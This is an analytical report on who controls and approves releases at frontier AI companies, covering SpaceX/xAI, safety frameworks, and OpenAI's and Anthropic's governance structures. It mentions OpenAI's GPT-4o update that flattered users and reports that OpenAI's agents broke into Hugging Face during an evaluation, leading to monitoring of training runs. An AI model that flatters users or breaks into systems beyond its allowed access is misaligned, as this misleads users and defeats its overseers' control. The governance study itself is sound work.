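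In 2026 Meta replaced Llama with a line of models called Muse, and it delayed the launch of one of them over safety and security concerns. ETV Bharat reported that in September Zuckerberg cited the delay when he suggested that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. The delay fits the claim that a founder who can't be dismissed is freer to postpone a launch. But the account comes from Zuckerberg himself, in support of his own position, and it doesn't establish whether he ordered the delay or accepted his staff's advice. OpenAI also held back a model that year, although Altman has no comparable voting control, so a delay doesn't require a founder with a majority of the votes.

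### Does control make it easier to stop?

A controlling founder who wants to stop a training run can do so more easily than almost any other chief executive. No investor can replace him for it, and he doesn't have to win over a divided board. His main worry would be losing researchers who dislike the pause to a competitor. But if he wants to continue, the directors and shareholders can't make him stop. Safety therefore depends heavily on his judgment and on what his staff dare to tell him.

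Musk's pay gives him a financial reason to keep developing AI. He can earn 302 million restricted shares, worth about $41 billion at the offering price, only if SpaceX completes data centers away from Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing power a year. A long pause in AI development would make those data centers harder to justify. But an AI disaster could keep SpaceX from reaching the market values he needs, which gives him some financial reason for caution.

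A small stake leaves a founder freer to act either cautiously or recklessly, because he loses less when the company's value falls. If a pause reduced SpaceX's value by $10 billion, Musk would lose $4.6 billion with 46% of the shares but only $360 million with 3.6%. Bebchuk and Kastiel worry about a founder with a small stake because he has less reason to protect the shareholders' money. For the same reason, he might find it easier to give up revenue for safety, but he would also lose less if a reckless release ruined the company.

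### Being protected and being needed

Altman had no special legal protection in November 2023, so he was entrenched only because he was hard to replace. Musk may be hard to replace too, since many investors bought SpaceX shares because he runs it. As long as they still value his leadership, they would probably vote to keep him anyway, so the removal clause makes little difference.

The clause would become important if they changed their minds. If Grok fell far behind its competitors and an obviously better leader was available, a chief executive who relied on being needed would be vulnerable, but Musk could stay as long as he kept enough Class B stock. The seven-year limit that the pension funds wanted would have forced him to win the other shareholders' support at some point. SpaceX also provides no test of the prediction that boards are slower to dismiss a chief executive who is hard to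 replace, because its board can't dismiss Musk however easy he is to replace.

### Power without accountability

At OpenAI in 2023, the directors had the right to decide, but Microsoft had the chips and the staff had the skills. Musk has most of these things at SpaceX. He is its chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman, he elects its directors, and the company runs its own data centers, so other people have few ways to block him. His control is not quite complete, because he can't personally check every change to a model and engineers with production access can still act without him.

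When one person holds both formal authority and effective power, it is clear whom to blame, but accountability also requires someone who can demand an explanation and penalize an inadequate one. A SpaceX director who received a serious staff warning through the channel that California's SB 53 requires could question Musk, or resign and say why, but could not get him dismissed. Musk could replace most of the board without calling a meeting, because the charter lets a majority of Class B act by written consent.

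Government agencies can still penalize Musk, because the removal clause binds only SpaceX's shareholders and directors. In 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, charged him with fraud after he tweeted that he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private. He and Tesla each paid $20 million, and he had to give up the chairmanship of Tesla for at least three years. But the commission's job is to protect investors, so Musk could release a dangerous model without breaking the rules he was charged with breaking at Tesla, as long as he told investors the truth beforehand.

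## Who signs off on a release, and what happens when safety staff object

Developers are supposed to specify in their safety frameworks who must approve a new model. Twelve companies that made safety commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024 have published such a framework. In most of these frameworks, management makes the final decision and safety staff advise.

### Five frameworks compared

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff test each new frontier model and write up the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model is dangerous enough to need special protections, they describe the protections in a Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from several departments, reviews the reports and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and may accept whatever risk remains. The board can reverse the decision.

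For the other four companies, the table below follows the framework versions examined in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). xAI published a new framework in December 2025 and Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so their rows describe rules they have since replaced. "Nobody named" means the framework adds nothing to the board's ordinary legal power over its executives.

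| Company and version | Who assesses | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | What the rules cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Staff run the tests, and the Safety Advisory Group judges the results. | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | The board | Release, some internal use, and development at the highest risk level |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Staff | No standing group, though staff and outside experts may comment | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Nobody named, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the reports | Release and further training |
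| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (2025) | Staff | Nobody named | An "appropriate governance function" | Nobody named | Release, and large-scale internal use for some risks |
| Meta (2025) | Staff, with reviewers from several fields | The same reviewers | A leadership team | Nobody named | Release and development |
| xAI (August 2025) | Staff | Nobody named | Not clearly stated | Nobody named | Mainly systems in use |

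Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework named three internal councils that might review a model, but version 3.0 replaced them with an unspecified "governance function".

OpenAI's advisory group is less independent than its place in the procedure suggests. The chief executive or his delegate appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the final decisions within the group. Management can also decide without the group. OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster", so it cannot delay a launch by withholding its recommendation, even if it wants more time to study the model.

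The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, set a firmer limit. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could develop it further only if the risk was "high" or lower, according to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023). In 2025 the company dropped the "medium" level, which it said had played no practical part in its work. It can now release a model with High capability once the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Staff also had to use judgment to score the risk under the old rule, but an objector can no longer point to a score that forbids the release.

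OpenAI can also lower its own safeguards if another company releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. The people who want to release the model decide whether these conditions hold.

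The rules are weaker before release. OpenAI can use a model with High biological capability internally without safeguards against misuse, but must have them in place before offering it to outsiders. A model with High cybersecurity capability also needs safeguards against its own misbehavior for large-scale internal use. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the framework requires only security controls for High capability in AI research. OpenAI defines that level as equivalent to giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, so a model could greatly speed up the company's research before stricter safeguards were required. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

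### Who employs the testers

Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı* reported that in July 2026 OpenAI put its safety department under Mia Glaese, whose role expanded to vice president of research and safety. The *Financial Times* reported that the company had also disbanded the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team remains, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

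Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, argued that the merger would give safety engineers a say much earlier, while others were still designing models and products. That is a real advantage, because a problem is easier to fix before training than a week before launch. But Fama and Jensen would object that the same executive is now responsible for both proposing and checking models. A tester who thinks a model is unsafe has to persuade a manager who is also responsible for finishing it.

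OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) describes the company's current process, which has separate safeguards for research, internal use and release, with a safety review at each stage. Staff may take their conclusions to the Safety Advisory Group. If staff can choose whether to do so, the process is looser than the 2025 rule, under which the group reviewed every release the framework covered.

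### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and her colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. Scores for each criterion ranged from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and vague wording such as "we may consider" received a lower score than a firm promise. One researcher scored governance and another scored the rest, and two more reviewed all the results.

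Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Governance scores ranged from 7% to 49%, with a median of 20%. A company that copied the best governance commitment any company had made on each criterion would have scored 75%, so most of what each company lacked was already in competitors' documents.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Rules for deciding on a release | Someone to challenge management | Board committee on risk |
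|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 75% | 50% | 90% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 75% | 25% | 10% or less |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 50% or more | 10% or less | 10% or less |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 10% | 10% or less | 10% or less |

Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide on a release, but seven scored 10% or less for giving anyone the job of challenging that decision. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero for using internal auditors, who could check whether staff had followed the procedure. All twelve scored zero for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

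These scores rate documents, so a careless company with good drafters would outscore a careful one with a brief framework. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and mention that xAI released Grok 4 without the model report it had promised. They also scored whether a process existed, not whether it was good. OpenAI's advisory group earned 90% as an advisory committee even though management appoints it and can ignore it.

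The ranking also warrants caution because SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, and because rankings depend heavily on the method. Another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% because it considered more than the frameworks. The finding about challenge is more reliable than the ranking, since anyone can check whether the frameworks give someone the right to object.

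### What the law makes companies write down

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe the internal governance practices that ensure they carry it out, and how they review their risk assessments when they decide to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. Failing to follow the framework can bring a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

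New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law close to California's.

The European Union's rules are more specific about staff responsibilities. A developer can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice and sending its framework to the EU's AI Office. Signatories must assign four jobs: overseeing the risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing independent assurance. The executive who monitors the work may not also run research or product development. Signatories must give the people in these jobs adequate resources, explicitly including computing power. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security,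 and Meta refused to sign.

OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. It later asked California to extend SB 53 so that developers must monitor their models during training and testing, according to its *Pacing our model development*. None of these laws gives a safety team a veto. A company could write a procedure in which its chief executive decides alone after hearing advice, and California's law would then hold the company to it.

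### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users shows what happened to an objection that fell outside the framework. According to OpenAI's account, published a week later, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of users' feedback, their saved memories and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. People tend to like agreement, and OpenAI believed the new signal had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

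The automated tests before launch generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery. Some expert testers had doubts, mostly about the model's tone and style, but they did not identify flattery as the problem.

OpenAI therefore had to decide whether the favorable numbers from these tests and the user trial outweighed a few testers' unease. It wrote that "we decided to launch the model" without naming anyone. Outsiders can't tell whether Altman, a delegate or a product manager decided, or whether that person heard the testers' doubts in full.

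OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised ten days before the rollout ended on April 25, would probably not have helped the testers. It covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The same revision removed persuasion from the risks the framework tracks and left it to other policies. OpenAI therefore had little reason to send the Safety Advisory Group a minor update that made a chatbot too agreeable.

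OpenAI later promised to let doubts about a model's personality, honesty, or reliability block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and user trials looked good. It also promised to explicitly approve a model's behavior before each launch, test for flattery, give more weight to hands-on testing, offer an optional early trial to users who wanted to give feedback, and publish fuller release notes. These changes addressed the actual mistake, but OpenAI did not say who could block a launch on these grounds, so a tester who felt something was wrong still had to convince whoever ran the launch.

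### A fifth of the computing power

When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, it promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort. The promise covered only compute already secured, so if the company's supply later grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of the total. According to Kahn's unnamed sources, the team never came close to receiving that amount.

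Leike supported part of this account under his own name. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". With both leaders gone, OpenAI dissolved the team about ten months after announcing it and moved the remaining members into other research groups.

Altman replied to Leike's criticism by agreeing that the company had a lot more to do. That summer, OpenAI told US senators, in answer to their questions, that it had always meant the 20% for safety work across the company, not for one team. The word "effort" can be read that way, but OpenAI made the promise when it announced that team. This reading also makes the promise almost impossible to check, because OpenAI decides which of its work counts as safety and can include tests that help to launch a product as well as long-term studies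 that might delay one.

OpenAI had some reason to depart from the old percentage. Chips are scarce, and a team that can't yet use its share well shouldn't leave them idle. Other safety teams needed computing power too. But if the executives thought the percentage was wrong, they could have announced a new one, and the team could have argued with them in public.

### Why advice is not a veto

A safety team has to find a problem, prove it well enough to persuade others, and then stop the release. The first two steps usually require chips, which the Superalignment team lacked. Stopping the release requires either the right to refuse approval, which the GPT-4o testers lacked, or control of the release software.

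Whether a model can be released without the safety team's approval affects how much computing power the team gets. Suppose that testing a model properly takes 1,000 chips for two weeks, but the team has only 500 chips and so needs four weeks. The launch is due in two weeks, and each week of delay costs the company $50 million. If the team only advises, the launch goes ahead on time with half the tests done, and nobody has a commercial reason to give the team more chips. If the team must sign off first, the shortage would delay the launch by two weeks and cost the company $100 million, so the chief executive will probably find another 500 chips quickly.

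OpenAI adopted a similar rule for training in August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) required continuous monitoring of tool-using training runs and tests of its most capable models. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Glaese said people were also "unable to proceed with their workloads" until their runs met the new security standards.

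The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. This is a different quantity from the 20% OpenAI promised in 2023, but OpenAI was willing to pay for it because the affected runs could not continue without the monitoring. The teams can pause running jobs but not releases, and management can change the rule.

Advisers can still decide the outcome in practice, which Aghion and Tirole call having real authority. A chief executive who has no other information about whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon will probably follow the safety team's advice. The GPT-4o testers had less influence because management also had results from the user trial, which supported the launch. Safety staff therefore have the least influence on questions that commercial data also seem to answer.

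### One decider or several vetoes?

Many managers would say one person should decide and take the blame if the decision is bad. When several teams can each block a release, a team that refuses doesn't bear the consequences of the delay, so it may refuse too often. Each team may also check less carefully because it expects the others to notice any problem.

Giving several teams a veto can block many safe models. If five teams each wrongly block 10% of safe models, independently of one another, together they will block 41%. But if each team also catches half of the dangerous models, the five together will stop about 97% of them, compared with 50% for a single team. Real teams rely on many of the same tests, so their mistakes overlap and both effects are smaller. Whether the extra refusals are worth it depends on how much harm a dangerous release would do. One decider is probably better for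 a change in a chatbot's tone, but several vetoes are worth having for a model that could help to kill thousands of people, even if they delay a few safe models.

The case for a single decider also depends on accountability, which OpenAI weakened in 2025 when it wrote "we decided". This argument supports OpenAI's framework, in which the chief executive is responsible for naming the decider, better than Google DeepMind's, in which an unnamed body approves the model. Accountability also requires that someone be able to penalize the decider. Directors can do that to most chief executives, at least in law, but not to Musk.

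A company could keep a single decider and still give objections some force. It could let the safety team delay a release for a fixed period, say two weeks. After that, the chief executive could overrule the team only in writing, and the objection would go straight to the directors. This would be a weak veto, but the directors would hear about the dispute before the launch, in the objectors' own words. OpenAI promises to document its advisory group's recommendations and reasons, and the board's safety committee may ask for them. It has not promised to send the committee every recommendation that the chief executive rejects, so the directors have to know about a disagreement before they can ask about it.

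## OpenAI's structure after October 2025

Under agreements that OpenAI made with two state attorneys general in October 2025, a committee of its nonprofit can now stop a release that the chief executive has approved. This gives directors who hear a safety team's objection an option besides dismissing the chief executive. OpenAI accepted the agreements to complete a restructuring that made it easier to raise money.

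### How the nonprofit kept control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its commercial business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The nonprofit would have become a charity for causes such as health care and education. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had begun reviewing the company's plans in October 2024. She represents the beneficiaries of Delaware's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). After she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, intervened, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in charge. The nonprofit would also own a stake worth more than $100 billion, according to Taylor's *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (2025).

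On October 28, OpenAI replaced its for-profit limited liability company with OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft received roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft also kept access to OpenAI's technology through 2032.

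The nonprofit gave up its right to all profits above the investors' caps. In return it got its shares and a warrant, which will give it more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

The Foundation's percentage stake in OpenAI Group falls whenever the company issues new shares to investors. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, estimated that a funding round in March 2026 might have reduced the stake to 22.3%. This dilution affects the Foundation's wealth but not its control, which comes from a separate class of stock called Class N. As the only Class N holder, the Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can remove any of them at any time. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, called it unusual for a minority shareholder to have such oversight, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*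 (2025).

Only the Foundation can appoint directors, but both it and the shareholders can remove them. Under OpenAI Group's charter, shareholders can do so by a two-thirds vote, as Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out. Without the Foundation, they can remove at most a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share has one vote and the Foundation opposes a removal with 26% of the shares, about 90% of the other shares would have to support it. If the Foundation held 22.3%, about 86% of the other shares would be enough. The Foundation would choose the removed director's replacement.

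### What the attorneys general obtained

Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or weaken the rights of the Class N shares. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to any of these, but it doesn't need the attorney general's permission. The Foundation's board may give up the Class N shares on the same notice, which would give the state three weeks to decide whether to go to court.

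OpenAI also promised to report publicly on its mission at least once a year, which is more than Delaware law requires. Senior executives must be available to meet the attorney general's staff every quarter.

Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance shareholders' returns against other interests. On safety and security issues, however, the agreements require OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission, and say that directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders". OpenAI has not published a definition of a safety or security issue. The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users could count as one, or as a fault in the product's tone. If management presents such a problem as a product question, the directors may also weigh revenue.

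### What the Safety and Security Committee can demand

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, not to the commercial company. It oversees the safety of OpenAI's model development and deployment, and it can require safeguards or halt a release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". If a new model passed every test in OpenAI's safety framework and Altman approved it, as the framework allows him to, the committee could still stop the release because it thought the tests had missed something, without having to show that anyone had broken a rule.

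The California agreement also required a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has not published this contract or the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority, so outsiders can't tell how far the right extends.

It is particularly unclear whether the committee can stop a training run. Its oversight of model development might imply that power, but the strongest measure in the public agreement is halting a release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during an internal evaluation, so there was no release to halt.

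The committee's chair may attend every meeting of the commercial board and its committees. He receives everything the commercial directors regularly receive, and anything else they get about safety and security. Management therefore can't tell the commercial board about a danger without the chair also being informed. This doesn't help if management tells neither the board nor the chair. The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 complained that information had been withheld from them.

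OpenAI Group must also provide the staff, models and research access that the Foundation reasonably needs, without charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could therefore ask for several engineers and have them test an unreleased model without going through Altman's managers. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, this would raise the directors' chance of being informed.

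There is little sign that the committee has used this right. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires that March, to run its grants and general operations, and still had no chief executive. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit, Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described OpenAI Group as the part that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about where safety researchers worked, so he may not have meant to deny the committee's role.

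The best evidence that the committee is more than a formality is the testimony of its chair, Zico Kolter. In May 2026, before that summer's training pauses, he testified that the committee had twice formally requested that OpenAI delay a model. He said its requests for more data before a final review had also led to delays on many other occasions, and that there had been no pushback. He was describing his own committee under oath, and the public doesn't know which models it delayed, for how long or why. His testimony still suggests that the committee sometimes refuses to decide based only on what management first shows it.

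### The same people on two boards

When the restructuring took effect, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the board of OpenAI Group. The Delaware agreement required at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, to be off the Group board within a year.

In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY to both of its boards. In September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards, but the Foundation described him in its announcement as a non-voting observer on the commercial board.

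| Foundation director | Votes on the commercial board? | Business tie to OpenAI or its market |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Yes | Chief executive of OpenAI; invests in its partners and suppliers |
| Bret Taylor (chair) | Yes | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models |
| Adam D'Angelo | Yes | Runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Yes | His investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion data-center fund |
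| David Vélez | Yes | Runs Nubank, an OpenAI customer |
| Robin Vince | Yes | Runs BNY, an OpenAI customer |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Yes | None listed |
| Paul Nakasone | Yes | None listed |
| Nicole Seligman | Yes | None listed |
| Zico Kolter | No, observer | None listed |
| Paul Christiano | No, observer | Joined after the campaign made its list |

Not For Private Gain lists the directors' business ties, which differ in importance. A delayed model could hold up Taylor's products at Sierra, whereas OpenAI is only one of many suppliers to BNY, a large bank. All of these directors except Altman can count as independent under the agreements, because they aren't employees or managers. The commercial board itself decides whether any other relationship could compromise a director's judgment.

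Christiano is the most promising of the new board members. He can understand a technical report without relying on the people who wrote it, and he also sits on the safety committee. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) reports that he has said publicly that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. The Foundation said its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

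Christiano's appointment clearly meets Delaware's condition. California's condition requires one more "current" director of the nonprofit to serve only on the nonprofit's board. On a strict reading, someone who was already a director in October 2025 should have left the commercial board. But appointing an outsider with Christiano's expertise probably does more for the committee's independence than moving an existing director would have.

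### Is the overlap a weakness?

OpenAI says it kept the boards largely the same "to avoid fragmented governance", and so that its mission and commercial success would advance together. Directors who sit on both boards learn about the business firsthand, while a completely separate Foundation board might know only what the company chose to send it. OpenAI also cites the Foundation's resources, and *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) describes it as one of the best-resourced philanthropic organizations ever.

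The tax law scholar Ellen Aprill thinks the settlement protects the mission better than the earlier proposals, which would have reduced the nonprofit mainly to handing out grants. But she told Stokel-Walker that because so many directors sit on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

On safety, the legal duties of directors who serve on both boards conflict less than the overlap suggests, because both boards require them to put the mission first. The difficulty comes from psychology and habit. A director who approves a sales plan that depends on a new model in the morning will find it awkward to stop that model in the afternoon. The agreements require these directors to take annual training on their duties, which the commercial company's own compliance officer helps to give.

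Another concern is the warrant, which Not For Private Gain argues could bias the safety committee toward speed because the Foundation gains most if OpenAI grows very fast. The incentive does seem to point that way, though the committee's members don't receive the money themselves. The warrant's 15-year term also gives the Foundation a reason to avoid a disaster that would ruin the company.

### Altman's interests outside OpenAI

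Agency theory usually starts with a manager who owns too little of the company she runs. Altman is an extreme case, with no direct equity in OpenAI and a 2024 salary of $66,000. But he personally holds stakes in hundreds of startups, some of which do business with OpenAI, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Mint republished in April 2026.

The largest conflict of interest involves Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman invested $375 million in 2021. Investors valued Helion at $5.4 billion in January 2025. Altman proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion's next funding round, at a valuation of roughly $35 billion. Unnamed sources said that some employees doubted the technology and that some stayed out of an internal chat channel about the deal because they feared a court might read their messages.

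OpenAI refused to invest in Helion, but it signed a contract for the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035. Helion has mentioned the contract to investors while raising money. Altman left Helion's board in March 2026, saying it was difficult to be on both boards once the companies were exploring large-scale work together.

The same report describes two other cases. In 2025 Altman proposed that OpenAI buy or take control of Stoke Space, a rocket company in which his family office had invested. People close to OpenAI said in December that talks about a deal were no longer active, though the companies kept discussing a launch agreement. In January 2026 OpenAI announced an investment in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface company that Altman had helped start. He sits on its board, but his spokesperson said he owned no equity in it.

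Altman had recused himself from OpenAI's decisions about Helion. In Fama and Jensen's terms, he initiated the investment and other people refused to ratify it, which is how separating those two roles should work. But his recusal couldn't stop employees from knowing what he wanted, and it didn't prevent OpenAI from helping Helion in another way. The electricity contract may still be a sensible purchase for a company that needs a lot of power, but outsiders can't judge because they haven't seen its terms.

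Some of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 had complained that they knew too little about his investments. The next board created an audit committee to review conflicts of interest and adopted a stricter policy, but never disclosed the details. Taylor told the *Journal* that he saw every day why Altman was "so uniquely qualified" to lead the company. The same article reported that some shareholders privately doubted whether Altman should lead OpenAI through a listing, and had suggested Taylor as a successor.

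Giving Altman shares in OpenAI wouldn't necessarily resolve his conflicts of interest. Suppose a chief executive owns 20% of a startup, and her company overpays the startup by $200 million in a deal. She gains $40 million through the startup. If she owns none of her own company, she loses nothing, and if she owns 5% of it, she loses $10 million and is still $30 million better off. Only a stake of 20% or more would remove her reason to favor the deal. Shares in OpenAI would also give Altman a new reason to release models quickly. It would be more effective for people who don't depend on him to review each deal, and for OpenAI to publish the terms.

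### The verdict that left the charity question open

In May 2026 a jury ruled against Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI because he had sued too late. It did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charity he helped to found, so the verdict doesn't establish that OpenAI's conduct or new structure was faithful to the mission. On appeal, Musk would have to overcome the finding on timing before the charity question could matter.

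The attorneys general are better placed to raise it. Bonta relied on information from OpenAI when he decided not to object, and he reserved all his rights if that information turned out to be wrong. Either side can take a dispute over the California agreement to the Superior Court in San Francisco. In its September review, Not For Private Gain judged that OpenAI was complying, or presumably complying, with most of the terms. It called compliance doubtful on the mission-only duty, resources for the nonprofit and directors' independence. These are a critic's judgments based on partial information, and no court has ruled on them.

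### The delayed share listing

*OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* (Wheatley, 2026) reported on June 8 that the company had taken the first formal step toward selling shares to the public. It had hired Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*). In April the *Journal* had still expected a listing in 2026, but by August Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, was telling staff that it would come in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). Brockman later said he believed OpenAI would be ready in 2027 (TechCentral.ie, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). Meanwhile, the company was trying to raise about $30 billion privately, at a valuation that could exceed $1.4 trillion, partly in case the listing slipped again.

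A public listing would not necessarily weaken the Foundation, because it could keep its Class N shares while new investors buy ordinary ones. OpenAI has not yet confirmed that the Class N shares and the safety committee's contract will continue unchanged. It would have to settle at least the question of the Class N shares in a prospectus, and American disclosure rules would require it to reveal large deals with companies in which Altman has a material interest.

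With public shareholders, OpenAI would also have a daily share price that reflected the committee's decisions. Directors are not allowed to consider that price when deciding safety questions, but employees who own shares can, and so can investors deciding whether to vote against a director.

### Could this board do what the board of 2023 could not?

Dismissing Altman has become slightly harder on paper. David Schizer, the law professor who testified for Musk, found that bylaws adopted in October 2025 require two thirds of OpenAI Group's non-employee directors to agree, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). OpenAI Group has eight such directors, so if Schizer is right, dismissal takes six votes instead of the five needed for a simple majority.

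The Foundation could get around this rule. If its 11 directors decide by simple majority, six of them could act, for example Kolter, Christiano and four of the eight who serve on both boards. They could remove two of the other four from the commercial board. The four in the majority who sit on that board would then be two thirds of its six remaining non-employee directors, which is enough to dismiss the chief executive. Treating colleagues this way would be extraordinary, but the Foundation's legal control would permit it.

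The directors no longer need a founder's vote to remove Altman, as they did in 2023, because he is the only employee on either board. But they are less likely to want a confrontation with him. All of them except D'Angelo joined as part of his return or after it, and Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the Foundation's directors as largely deferring to him.

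Whether a dismissal of Altman would last depends on who else supported it. In 2023 the board had no successor whom investors and staff trusted. If shareholders now regard Taylor as a credible replacement, the board could probably dismiss Altman for poor results or a conflict of interest without having to reinstate him. Dismissing him for the sake of the mission, against investors' wishes, would be about as risky as it was in 2023, because staff own shares in a company now worth far more, and competitors with plenty of chips would be eager to hire them.

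The power to delay a release is more useful because using it puts much less at risk. If the committee holds back a model for two weeks, employees keep their jobs, their shares and their chief executive, so they have no reason to threaten to leave together. This may be why Kolter met no pushback. Investors and staff could lose a great deal if the committee stopped OpenAI's most important model for six months just before a listing, and the committee would then need the support of the rest of the Foundation's board. That board can change the committee's authority if it gives the attorney general advance notice, and nine of its 11 members also sit on the board of the company that would lose money from the delay.

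## Anthropic's trust and its founders' voting share

Anthropic's overseers are more separate from the business than OpenAI's. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects most of Anthropic's directors. When Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, the trust kept that right, and the seven founders received a single share that carries more votes than all the others combined on most other questions. Anthropic said in its prospectus that the structure had no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

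### Five classes of stock

Anthropic has five classes of stock. Some carry votes, some carry economic rights (a claim on the company's profits and value), and one carries both. NDTV Profit outlines what each class does, and thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* adds details about the holders.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other early holders | General matters, with one vote per share | Yes |
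| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon, and a charitable fund | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Four of the seven board seats | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company made up of the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters | No |

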